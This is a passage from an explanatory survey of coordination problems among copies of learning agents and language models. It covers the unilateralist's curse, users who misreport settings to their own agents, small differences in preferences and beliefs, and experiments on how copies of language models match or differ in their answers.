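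It is not obvious who should have a vote. People who thought a change was a bad idea may never have learned how to make it, so a vote among those who could make it will lean towards approval. If only owners who have taught themselves to edit the map can vote on a shortcut, for example, cautious owners will have little say. Passengers and other drivers might also deserve a vote, since the shortcut affects them. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether to include someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result. That person would gain influence over the others without accepting any limit in return.

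### Objections to conformity

One objection is that much of human progress came from people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse could have done some good by countering that deference.

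That last reply implies that removing the curse alone could make matters worse if people are still too deferential, a point the 2013 version states more openly. This could easily happen in a fleet. Most owners never touch their software, from lack of time or fear of breaking something, so helpful changes may already be too rare. The model assumes that every owner considers the change and acts whenever their estimate is positive, so it overstates the danger if only a few do.

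*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. It holds that people who want to stop an action should point to the specific harm it might cause. This is reasonable when the harm is easy to identify beforehand, but an owner with a misleadingly good estimate doesn't see any specific harm. The number of other owners who could have acted and didn't is still evidence that the action may be harmful.

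The 2013 version also raises the worry that conformity would help already powerful groups hold together. For example, the members of a criminal cartel might all believe they are serving the common good, but society benefits if each is quick to leave.

Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks institutions often manage the problem already. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. An owner with a doubtful shortcut is in the same position if the company checks each shortcut before other taxis use it, but without that check, the first optimistic owner decides for all of them.

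Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has not yet built such protections, and he names future artificial intelligence as an example of all three. Rare disasters are especially difficult because people have so little data that they must rely on their own models, which can disagree widely. For example, a change to a taxi's braking might save time every day but cause a serious crash once in several years. Most owners would never see the crash in their tests, so they would overestimate the change's value, and even a majority vote could approve it.

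## Users who give their own learning agent false settings

Some copies keep learning after installation instead of following a fixed policy. The owner tells the software what a trip is worth or what fuel costs, and the software works out how to act. The owner can therefore change the copy's behaviour without touching the code, by entering a false number, and the other copies, which are also learning, will react.

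Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, modelled this as a game between the users. Each user *i* has a true type *s*ᵢ, which describes what the user really wants, and enters a declaration *p*ᵢ into a learning agent. The agents then play the same game for *T* rounds, and each sees what all of them did in earlier rounds. Agent *i* tries to earn as much as it can according to *p*ᵢ, but the user's payoff depends on *s*ᵢ:

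*U*ᵢ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵗ),

where *a*ᵗ lists the actions of all the agents in round *t*. Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' choice of declarations a *meta-game*. It is *manipulation-free* if truthful declarations by everyone are a Nash equilibrium, so that no user can gain by being the only one to enter something false.

The users' agents minimise *regret*, the difference between what an agent has earned and what the best single action would have earned if the others had behaved the same way. If average regret falls to zero, the agent is doing about as well as any fixed action could. This doesn't guarantee that its user does best by telling it the truth, because the other agents are also learning, and what they learn depends on what this agent does. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) explains that such learning rules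 treat the other agents as if they were part of the environment. An agent that follows one therefore doesn't try to influence the others, but its user can do so by giving it false settings.

### Two firms that understate their costs

Kolumbus and Nisan illustrate this with *Cournot competition*, in which two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. In their example, the price is 1 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms enter their true costs, each agent learns to produce 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each firm earns 1/36.

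Suppose one firm enters a cost of 3/8 instead. Its agent now produces 1/4, and the other firm's agent cuts back to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, so the first firm, whose real cost is still 1/2, earns 1/32 and the other firm earns 1/64. The false report is profitable only because the other agent adapts. If that agent had kept producing 1/6, the price would have dropped to 7/12 and the first firm would have earned 1/48, less than it earned by entering its true cost.

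The second firm has the same incentive. At the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms enter a cost of 2/5, both agents produce 1/5, and each firm earns 1/50, which is less than it would have earned if both had entered their true costs.

Misreporting doesn't always end this badly. In another of their games, one user has a *dominant* action (one that is best whatever the other player does), and both users do better when they both misreport than when they both tell the truth. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, a user can often gain by being the only one to misreport. But at the equilibrium of the meta-game, both users earn exactly what they would have earned by telling the truth.

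Later work has extended the model to agents that can pay one another (*Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, 2024) and to auctions. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users gain by misreporting to their agents in second-price auctions, which economists value because human bidders do best by bidding truthfully. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) presents a redesigned auction in which the most a user can gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The users in all these examples have different payoffs.

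### When a common payoff removes the temptation

Kolumbus and Nisan do not treat users with a common payoff as a separate case, so the argument here applies their model rather than reporting one of their results. Some games have a single equilibrium that can be found by repeatedly eliminating *dominated* actions, which earn less than some other action whatever the other players do. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that regret-minimising agents end up at that equilibrium on average. Marschak and Radner noted that with a common payoff, the combination of actions that earns the most is always a Nash equilibrium. The single equilibrium must therefore be the best outcome in the table. Truthful users already get that outcome, so no false report can earn more, whether one user makes it or all of them do.

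Their result about dominant actions does not apply here for the same reason. They prove that a user with a dominant action will want to misreport, given enough freedom in what to enter, if the user could do better by committing to an action first and letting the other player respond. Economists call the result of such a commitment the *Stackelberg outcome*. Committing first cannot help a user who is already getting the highest payoff in the game.

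### Leading another copy to a better equilibrium

Many common-payoff games have several equilibria, and learning agents can settle on a worse one. Suppose Auto and Mobile take passengers across the city in two stages and must meet so that the passengers can change cars. The payoffs are:

| | Mobile goes to the airport | Mobile goes to the station |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto goes to the airport** | 3 | 0 |
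| **Auto goes to the station** | 0 | 2 |

Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each taxi goes to the airport with probability 2/5 and the fleet earns 1.2. If the taxis always meet at the station, neither agent has any regret, because going to the airport alone would have earned nothing. If the airport was closed while the agents were learning, they may keep meeting at the station long after the airport reopens.

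Auto's owner can get them out by changing one number. Going to the airport while Mobile is at the station really earns 0, but the owner enters 2.5. Under these settings, the airport earns Auto 3 instead of 0 if Mobile is also there, and 2.5 instead of 2 if Mobile is at the station, so it is always the better choice. Auto's agent learns to go to the airport every day. Mobile's agent still has the true payoffs, so it learns to follow, and the fleet earns 3. With the false number, the game has only one equilibrium, so any two regret-minimising agents will eventually reach it.

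Telling the truth is therefore not always an equilibrium of the meta-game, even when the users share a payoff. Always meeting at the station is a local symmetric optimum, so by the theorem of Emmons and colleagues, no unilateral change improves on it if the other copies stay as they are. Here only one user acts, but both copies change because Mobile is learning, so the theorem doesn't rule out an improvement. Mobile's owner also gains as much as Auto's, whereas the second firm in the Cournot example lost about 44% of its profit.

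*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a more general result. Under mild assumptions, a player who stops minimising regret can lead a single regret-minimising opponent to the Stackelberg outcome. When the players share a common payoff, this is the best outcome in the game. The paper is mainly about how to do this without knowing the opponent's payoffs, but with a common payoff, a user who knows their own payoffs already knows everyone else's.

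### What it costs to lead

The meta-game counts only long-run averages, so it leaves out what the fleet loses during the switch. Suppose the two taxis have met at the station for 100 days and use fictitious play, in which each agent responds to its tally of the other's past actions. The basic version does not guarantee low regret, but it makes the delay easy to calculate. Mobile's agent switches only when Auto has gone to the airport on more than 2/5 of all days, which takes 67 days. The fleet earns nothing on those days, 134 less than if both taxis had kept meeting at the station, and then needs 134 days at the airport to recover the loss.

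The owner also has to leave the false number in place for a while. By the time Mobile switches to the airport, Auto's tally shows Mobile at the station on 167 days, so Auto would go back to the station if the owner restored the true settings then. The two taxis have to meet at the airport for 112 days before Auto's agent would choose the airport with true settings.

Learning can take far longer in larger games. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) studies *regret matching*, a rule by which an agent favours the actions that would have earned it the most in past rounds. The paper proves that when two agents with the same payoff use this rule and update at the same time, the number of rounds they need to get close to an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

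An owner who can choose a copy's actions one by one may be able to lead a teammate with less lost payoff than an owner who can only enter settings. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) describes an agent leading a teammate that always chooses the best response to the leader's last action. The pair starts at a payoff of 25 a round, and the best outcome earns 40. If the leader goes straight to its part of the best outcome, the pair earns 0 for one round and 40 from then on. If the leader takes an intermediate action first, the pair earns 10, then 33, then 40, which is 3 more over the three rounds. A false setting that made the final action look dominant would make the leader go straight to it, and the pair would earn the lower total.

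With several learners to lead, one user may not be able to reach the best outcome at all. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, give an example with a leader and two teammates, B and C, each of which responds to what the other two agents did last. Once the leader has chosen its better action, the payoffs are:

| | C takes its first action | C takes its second action |
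|---|---|---|
| **B takes its first action** | 8 | 6 |
| **B takes its second action** | 4 | 20 |

Both teammates start with their first action, and neither will switch alone, because that would lower the payoff from 8 to 4 or 6. The leader can raise the team's payoff from 5 to 8 but not to 20. If each agent had its own user, B's user could make B's second action look dominant. C would then learn to follow, and the team would earn 20.

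### Two taxi owners with the same idea

False settings are riskier in the original taxi game, where the fleet earns 2 when the taxis go to different places and 1 when they go to the same place. Suppose Auto's owner enters payoffs that make driving home look better whatever Mobile does. Auto then always drives home, Mobile's agent learns to drive to work, and the fleet earns 2. But if Mobile's owner enters the same false payoffs, both taxis always drive home and the fleet earns 1. Neither agent will learn to drive to work, because its settings make driving home look better. The owners are in effect playing the taxi game themselves, choosing settings instead of destinations.

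If both owners had told the truth, the fleet would have earned an average of at least 1.5 in the long run. However often Mobile drives home, there is some destination that would earn Auto at least 1.5 on average if it always went there, so an agent whose regret falls to zero cannot earn less than that in the long run.

Whether a false report is worth the risk depends on how truthful agents would behave. Suppose two truthful agents would average 1.5, and Auto's owner thinks Mobile's owner will enter the same false payoffs with probability *s* and otherwise tell the truth. Misreporting then earns 2 − *s* on average and telling the truth earns 1.5 + 0.5*s*, so misreporting is better only if *s* is below 1/3. If truthful agents would settle on different destinations, as learners that take small steps usually do, the fleet earns 2 anyway and a false report can only lower that payoff.

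When the taxis need to meet, two owners can have the same idea without causing a problem. If both make the airport look dominant, both taxis go there immediately, and the fleet avoids the 67 days without earnings.

Some learning rules adjust so fast that their usual guarantees fail, which may give their users a stronger reason to misreport. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) studied a common rule that repeatedly multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that depends on how well the action performs. In one of their examples, two agents each choose one of two routes and do worse if they choose the same one, so the game has the same structure as the taxi game.

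With a very high learning rate, one version of the rule makes identical agents that start alike swing back and forth in step forever. We can calculate from the update formula that each agent's chance of choosing a given route alternates between about 86% and 14%. Two taxis that behaved this way would earn about 1.25 a day, and one owner could raise that to 2 with a false setting. But the developer could also raise earnings by switching to the other version of the rule, which converges to an equilibrium. For identical agents that start alike, this is the coin toss, which earns 1.5.

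### Learning rules that find the best equilibrium

A developer can also choose a rule that tends to leave bad equilibria. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) describes one for teams with a common interest. Agents experiment more when their joint policy is not the best one, so they spend most of their time at the best outcome. In its idealised form, however, the rule requires knowing whether the current joint policy is optimal.

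*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) proposes a rule that needs less information. Each agent holds a belief about what the others do, responds to it, and regularly tests it against what it observes. Even when the belief passes, the agent occasionally tries a new one, more often when its payoff is low. In the long run, the agents spend most of their time at an approximate equilibrium where the least satisfied agent is as satisfied as possible.

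Users can manipulate this rule by changing how an agent converts payoffs into satisfaction. In one example, two players want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. With identical settings, the agents spend time at both equilibria, going together to the opera or to football. If the football fan's agent subtracts 0.1 from its payoff before deciding how much to explore, the pair goes to football most of the time.

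This trick does nothing when all agents receive the same payoff. As long as every agent's satisfaction rises with its payoff, the equilibrium with the highest payoff also gives the least satisfied agent the most satisfaction. Agents using this rule would therefore mostly meet at the airport without anyone entering a false number.

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) extended the rule to repeated Cournot competition, among other games. They proved that each firm earns more than it would at the ordinary equilibrium if the agents are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to sharing a monopoly's profit. In the example from Kolumbus and Nisan, each firm would then earn 1/32 instead of 1/36, so that example's results also depend on the kind of agent the firms use.

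### Learning rules that resist manipulation

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, studied rules for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. They proved that if such a rule always leads to the highest total payoff when everyone uses it, then in some game a user can gain by switching to a different rule.

In the proof, one user keeps the same rule but feeds it distorted payoffs. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate. This user's agent treats a payoff of 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.8 as 0.9. The agents then settle on the outcome whose true payoffs are 0.8 for this user and 0 for the other.

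With a common payoff, this distortion also achieves nothing. If *n* users share a payoff *u* and one of them enters σ(*u*) instead, where σ is an increasing function, the agents maximise

(*n* − 1)*u* + σ(*u*),

which is highest where *u* is highest. The false 2.5 that Auto's owner entered is not a distortion of this kind, because it ranks a missed meeting above a meeting at the station.

A faulty copy can do more damage here than a dishonest user. Shah and Marden also tested an existing rule of this type with one agent acting at random. The other agents never settle, and in the long run every combination of actions is equally common. In the airport and station game, the fleet would average 1.25, although Mobile could raise that to 1.5 by always going to the airport.

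Other researchers use "manipulation" to mean exploiting a learner through the opponent's own actions, without any false report. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) summarises their findings for a single learner. An opponent can manipulate *mean-based* learners, which mostly choose whatever has earned the most on average so far, but not learners whose *swap regret* vanishes. Vanishing swap regret means that a learner could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another.

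Protecting several learners at once is much harder. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that independent learners may be open to manipulation as a group even if each has low swap regret. They construct rules that protect the group, but the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can give this protection in every game while keeping each learner's ordinary regret low.

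These protections would not stop Auto's owner from leading Mobile to the airport. Here, a learner resists manipulation if an opponent can do no better by varying its behaviour over time than by committing to one fixed strategy. Going to the airport every day is a fixed strategy, so a learner with low swap regret would also follow Auto there, as both owners would want.

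## Users whose payoffs nearly match, or whose beliefs differ

Taxi owners who split the fleet's takings may still want slightly different things, such as a car that finishes near home or less tyre wear. If these differences are at most ε, an owner who acts alone can gain no more than 2ε. But when several owners react at once, a difference too small to measure can cost the fleet much of its takings.

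### How a tiny preference tips a coin toss

Suppose both taxis toss a fair coin, and each owner gets an extra 0.01 when their own taxi drives to work and loses 0.01 when it drives home. If Mobile keeps tossing its coin, Auto's owner is no longer indifferent. Always driving to work gives Auto's owner 1.51 and tossing the coin gives 1.5, so always driving to work is the only best response. Mobile's owner reasons the same way. Both taxis drive to work, the fleet earns 1 instead of 1.5, and each owner ends up with 1.01.

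Each owner tried to gain 0.01 and lost 0.49. With a preference of 0.0001, the fleet would still lose 0.5, since the preference only has to break a tie. The bound of 2ε, here 0.02, still holds, because Auto's owner would have gained only 0.01 if Mobile had kept its coin. The bound does not limit what the owners lose when both act.

These preferences do harm because they are alike. If Mobile's owner preferred home, the taxis would go to different places and the fleet would earn 2. The harm comes from a mismatch between what the owners want and what the developer optimised, so it can occur even when the owners' payoffs are identical. Suppose every taxi that reaches the workplace earns the fleet an extra 0.01, but the developer left this out of the payoff used in training. Both owners then have the same reason to choose work, and if both do, the fleet earns 1.02 instead of 1.51.

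A developer who knew about the original preference could almost remove the problem. If both taxis drove home with probability 0.49, each owner would be indifferent again, and the fleet would lose only 0.0002. But the developer would need to know the preference exactly, because any error would end that indifference.

### Losses in random games

Emmons and colleagues measured this kind of loss in random games from their GAMUT experiments, using the games whose best shared policy was mixed. For each game, they found the infinitesimal change to the players' payoffs that would do the most damage. They then switched every player to a best response at once and recorded how far the original common payoff fell.

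The average fall ranged from about 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game. Averaged over the different numbers of actions, it was about 60% with two players, 73% with three, 78% with four and 85% with five. Larger groups can combine their actions in more ways, which probably makes the worst combination worse.

These losses are worst cases. When a player is indifferent between actions, a tiny preference can tip it toward any of them, and Emmons and colleagues chose the preferences that led to the worst combination. Other equally small preferences would have raised the payoff, as they do when the taxi owners like different places. The percentages also depend on where the payoff scale starts. The taxis lose a third of their payoff if the outcomes are worth 1 and 2, but they would lose all of it if the same outcomes were worth 0 and 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence that losses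 can be large than evidence of how much a typical fleet would lose.

The players also all moved at the same time. Owners who can see each other's changes and react in turn may avoid the loss, as the two taxi owners could.

### How much difference a policy can tolerate

Under a deterministic policy, users' payoffs can differ somewhat without giving any of them a reason to change their own copy. For example, the two taxis earn 3 if they meet at the airport and 2 if they meet at the station. If they always meet at the station, an owner who switches alone cuts the payoff from 2 to 0. A private preference could outweigh that loss only if the owner's payoffs differed from the common payoff by at least 1, with 1 added to the payoff for going to the airport and 1 taken from the payoff for going to the station.

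If switching alone lowers the common payoff by at least *L*, no owner has a reason to switch as long as every private payoff differs from the common one by less than *L*/2, however many owners are considering a change. For a coin toss, *L* is zero, so even the smallest difference can give an owner a reason to switch.

But *L* can be tiny even when the stakes are high. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents share almost the same objective and the only equilibrium is terrible. Each agent provides one part of a service and chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality *q* is the lower of the two choices. People care only about *q*. Each agent's payoff is *q* plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, 2 for each if they tied, and nothing for the agent that chose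 the higher quality.

Some of the payoffs are below, with the first agent's payoff given first:

| | Second agent: 7 | Second agent: 6 | Second agent: 5 | Second agent: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent: 6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent: 5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent: 0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

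If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 loses 1 in quality but gains 2 in bonus, so it gets 10. The other agent now gets only 6 and does best by dropping to 5. Each cut makes another one worthwhile until both agents reach 0, where each gets 2. Neither can then gain by raising its quality, because the service would stay at 0 and the other agent would collect the whole bonus. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms would converge to this outcome. Economists call this game the *Traveler's Dilemma*.

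A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but an arbitrarily small bonus can also lead to undercutting if there are enough quality levels. Suppose quality goes up in steps of 0.01, and the bonus is 0.03 for the lower choice and 0.015 for a tie. Undercutting by one step from a tie then lowers quality by 0.01 and adds 0.015 in bonus. No payoff differs from *q* by more than 0.03, yet agents that take turns undercutting each other still go from 7 to 0 in about 700 cuts. The first cut gains its agent only 0.005, which is within the 2ε bound. But the bound applies only to a change from the original optimum, and every later cut starts from a worse outcome.

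The slide depends on the bonus rewarding an agent for coming in below the other. If each agent instead saved a cent for every dollar's worth of quality it cut, it would lose more than it saved, and both would stay at 7. A taxi company would create this dangerous incentive if it gave a small prize to whichever owner spent less on maintenance. Both owners would then be better off if neither could change their copy, since each gets 9 when both agents stay at 7 and only 2 at the equilibrium.

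### One policy for owners who predict different things

Owners who receive exactly the same payoff can also disagree about how to earn it. The owners judging a shortcut disagreed because they had seen different evidence, so they could have resolved their disagreement by pooling that evidence. Other owners may know all of each other's evidence and still disagree because they started from different assumptions, or *priors*.

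Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked what a single machine should do for two users who have different priors and may also want different things. They looked for *Pareto optimal* policies, which no other policy can improve on for one user without being worse for the other, where each user judges by their own beliefs. They proved that at every step such a policy maximises

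*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂[*U*₂].

Here *w*ᵢ is user *i*'s starting weight, *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability that user *i*'s beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and *E*ᵢ[*U*ᵢ] is the payoff that user *i* now expects. If one user's beliefs gave the observations four times the probability that the other's did, that user's weight relative to the other's is now four times what it was at the start.

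In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27, so both prefer this to an even split. No robot that kept fixed weights on their interests could offer them both 27. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, describes such a robot as a device for settling bets. If Alice and Bob would both accept a further bet that the robot could settle, its policy is not yet Pareto optimal.

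Critch and Russell's formula also covers users with identical payoffs, although they do not treat that case separately. When *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the same, the users cannot bet against each other, because every outcome gives both the same payoff. The formula then describes a single decision-maker who is unsure which user's beliefs are right, starts with odds of *w*₁ to *w*₂, and updates those odds by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

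Suppose the fleet can spend each evening at the airport, where it earns 0.6, or at the stadium, where it earns 1 if the evening is busy and nothing if it is quiet. Auto's owner is sure that the stadium is busy on 80% of evenings, and Mobile's owner is sure that it is busy on 20%. The policy initially gives the two beliefs equal weight, which makes the stadium's expected earnings 0.5, so the fleet starts at the airport. If the owners then hear that the stadium was busy, the weights shift to 4 to 1 in favour of Auto's owner. The stadium's expected earnings rise to 0.68, and the fleet goes there the next evening. If the first three evenings are quiet instead, the weights shift to 64 to 1 in favour of Mobile's owner, and the fleet stays at the airport.

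### Why an owner might object afterwards

Critch and Russell suggest that such policies could make negotiations more successful, if the users still keep the deal once the bets are settled. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing. He now agrees with Alice about the colour, but he would gain by breaking the deal.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, by Desai, Critch and Russell, reports an experiment on how a losing user's prospects change. A simulated agent crosses a frozen lake towards one of two goals. One user wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds, while the other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of moves slip. On a lake where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row.

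The researchers ran 100 simulations from each point on the path to estimate how much reward the losing user still expected. The estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The user who wanted goal 1 had thought slipping was impossible, so that user's weight dropped to zero at once. Desai and colleagues warn that losing users may be tempted to end the cooperation.

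Users with a common payoff have less to object to. Bob has a grievance even after learning that he was wrong, but an owner who shares the takings has one only if the evidence hasn't changed their mind. Auto's owner might be in that position. If the stadium is busy on 80% of evenings, the probability of three quiet evenings in a row is only 0.8%, but an owner who is certain of the 80% figure will put them down to bad luck. That owner still expects 0.8 an evening from the stadium and thinks the fleet is losing 0.2 by waiting at the airport. They had good reason to accept the policy at the start, because they expected busy evenings to prove them right. A less certain owner would have learned from the quiet evenings and agreed with the move.

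Caring more about the fleet can make the conflict worse. Van den Steen shows in *Too Motivated?* that when people openly disagree about what is best to do, a strongly motivated agent is more likely to disobey and act on their own view. Groves relied on a share of the payoff to make employees act as a team, but under open disagreement this can have the opposite effect, because a dissenting owner with a larger share expects to gain more by overriding the policy. Van den Steen concludes that people who are subject to authority will have pay that depends only weakly on results. Van den Steen also argues in *The Limits of Authority* that open disagreement creates a trade-off between motivation and coordination when an organisation decides who should have authority. A fleet would face this trade-off in choosing between letting owners act on their own convictions and having one person decide for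 everyone.

Disagreement can also make a team more productive. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) models co-workers who all benefit from a project's returns but each bear the burden of their own effort. They disagree about how productive a technology is, and only a successful result reveals the answer. Optimists work harder at first because an early success would persuade the pessimists to work harder later. The pessimists work less, but the optimists' extra effort more than makes up for it, so teams that disagree more produce more than teams with the same average optimism that disagree less. When two technologies are equally good, a pair who favour different ones outperforms any pair who think alike.

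An owner who believes in the stadium might similarly put effort into testing it and persuading the others. But in Bonomi's model, a single success settles the question for everyone, and one worker's effort never interferes with another's. An owner who blames three quiet evenings on bad luck is harder to persuade, and taxis that test different ideas may fail to meet.

### Copies that act on different beliefs

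Separate copies with different beliefs can fail to coordinate even when their owners want the same outcome. Suppose the two taxis that must meet know that the airport may be closed. Meeting there earns 3 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, while meeting at the station always earns 2. The airport is the better choice only if its chance of being open is above two-thirds. Auto's copy puts that chance at 70% and Mobile's at 60%. Each copy works out the best place to meet and assumes the other will reach the same conclusion, so Auto goes to the airport, Mobile goes to the station, and the fleet earns nothing.

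The fleet would have earned more if both copies had used the same estimate, whether 60% or 70%. With 60%, it would have earned 2. With 70%, it would have earned 1.5 on average even if the true chance was only 50%. For these taxis, a small disagreement reduces earnings more than a large error that both copies share.

The copies also need to be right about each other's beliefs. If both put the chance at 70%, but Mobile's copy thinks Auto's copy puts it at 60%, Mobile will still go to the station. Game theorists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming all players start from a *common prior*. Copies from one developer can start with a common prior, but they lose it if an owner changes one copy's estimate. Even if the new estimate is more accurate, it may lower the fleet's earnings.

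The copies could instead average their estimates. The average of 70% and 60% is 65%, so both would go to the station and earn 2. But Auto's owner expects to earn 2.1 at the airport and can send both taxis there by making Auto report 80%, which raises the average to 70%. Mobile's owner can respond by making Mobile report a lower number. Owners who share a payoff can therefore have a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when they have no reason to misreport their preferences. Critch lists getting honest reports among the problems that a machine with several users would still have to solve.

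Small errors can matter more in larger teams. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) studies agents whose individual payoffs are close to a common objective. In one example, agents choose which parts of a region to monitor, and the team earns the total value of the parts that at least one agent covers. They all share this goal, but each relies on its own estimates of what the parts are worth. The agents take turns choosing whatever looks best to them, and their choices may never settle.

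Konda and colleagues proved that the agents' long-run payoff, as a fraction of the best possible, is on average at least

(1 − 4*n*β)/2,

or zero if this is negative, where β grows with the errors in the estimates and with the number of parts. Perfect estimates guarantee half of the best payoff. With ten parts and unbiased errors of about 1%, β is roughly 0.08, so the guarantee falls to 18% for two agents and disappears for four. Because the formula covers the worst possible case, a real team might do much better. But for a team of 96 agents to have any guarantee at all, the errors would have to be below about 0.03%.

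## Copies of one language model working for different users

Users of a language model can change their copies without any training, because they write the prompt, choose the tools and decide what information each copy sees. If all of these are the same for every copy, the copies will tend to give the same answers. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that two users who deploy the same deterministic algorithm with the same message get the highest possible payoff if their answers must match and the lowest if their answers must differ.

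Most language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can differ. To find out how often they do, Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. One group had only to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and a third for giving a different one. Both players won or neither did, so the payoffs were truly common, although for the models the reward was only a line in the prompt. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

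| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. When the task was to differ, one of two owners could have cut the average failure rate from 27% to 9% by switching to another model. This fits the theorem on unilateral changes, because the copies were not at a symmetric optimum. Both could have done better by choosing at random. For example, two players who each pick a random letter of the alphabet will pick the same one less than 4% of the time.

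When they had to give different answers, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma3-27B did so 93% of the time. Copies differed more often when told to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped them differ, but it made them worse at giving the same answer when they had to. Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the average result.

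Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar pattern in games with payoff tables. They told 13 models that the other players ran the same model, and asked each copy to maximise its own reward. Scores run from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemma 3 12B scored above 0 when both players gained by choosing the same action, and below −0.5 when both gained by choosing different actions. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better at choosing different actions, so not all language models have this weakness.

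### Identifiers that make copies act together

Small details in a prompt can determine whether copies act alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked four copies of a model to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. All four shared the same loss, (*f* − *q*)², where *f* was the fraction that took part and *q* was a target of one third. This made it a common-payoff game.

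The best shared strategy is for each copy to take part with probability 5/18, or about 28%, which gives an average loss of 0.053. Naming one copy to take part while the others stay out gives a loss of 0.007.

Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually took part if the number fell in the lowest third of its range. This worked about as well as separate random draws when each copy had a different identifier. When all four copies had the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups. Losses rose to 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, compared with 0.11 if no copy had ever taken part.

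If all four copies follow the rule exactly and see the same identifier, the average loss is 0.22. One owner acting alone could cut this to 0.13 by stopping their copy from ever taking part. The installed rule is not a symmetric optimum, because the copies would do better if they all ignored the identifier and drew separately.

Different identifiers don't always help. Some common formats begin with the time of creation, so identifiers made at the same moment start with the same digits. In Ezaki and colleagues' test, these digits put every identifier in the lowest third of the range. More than 90% of the copies took part, and the loss rose to 0.39 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.37 for Gemini. Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently reduced the harm from a shared identifier but did not remove it.

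### Agents that crowd one server

Copies can also crowd together when each user has a separate job to finish. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one last chance to send a job to one of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B could complete two. Server A had been out of service, but the agents learned that it had just completed a job.

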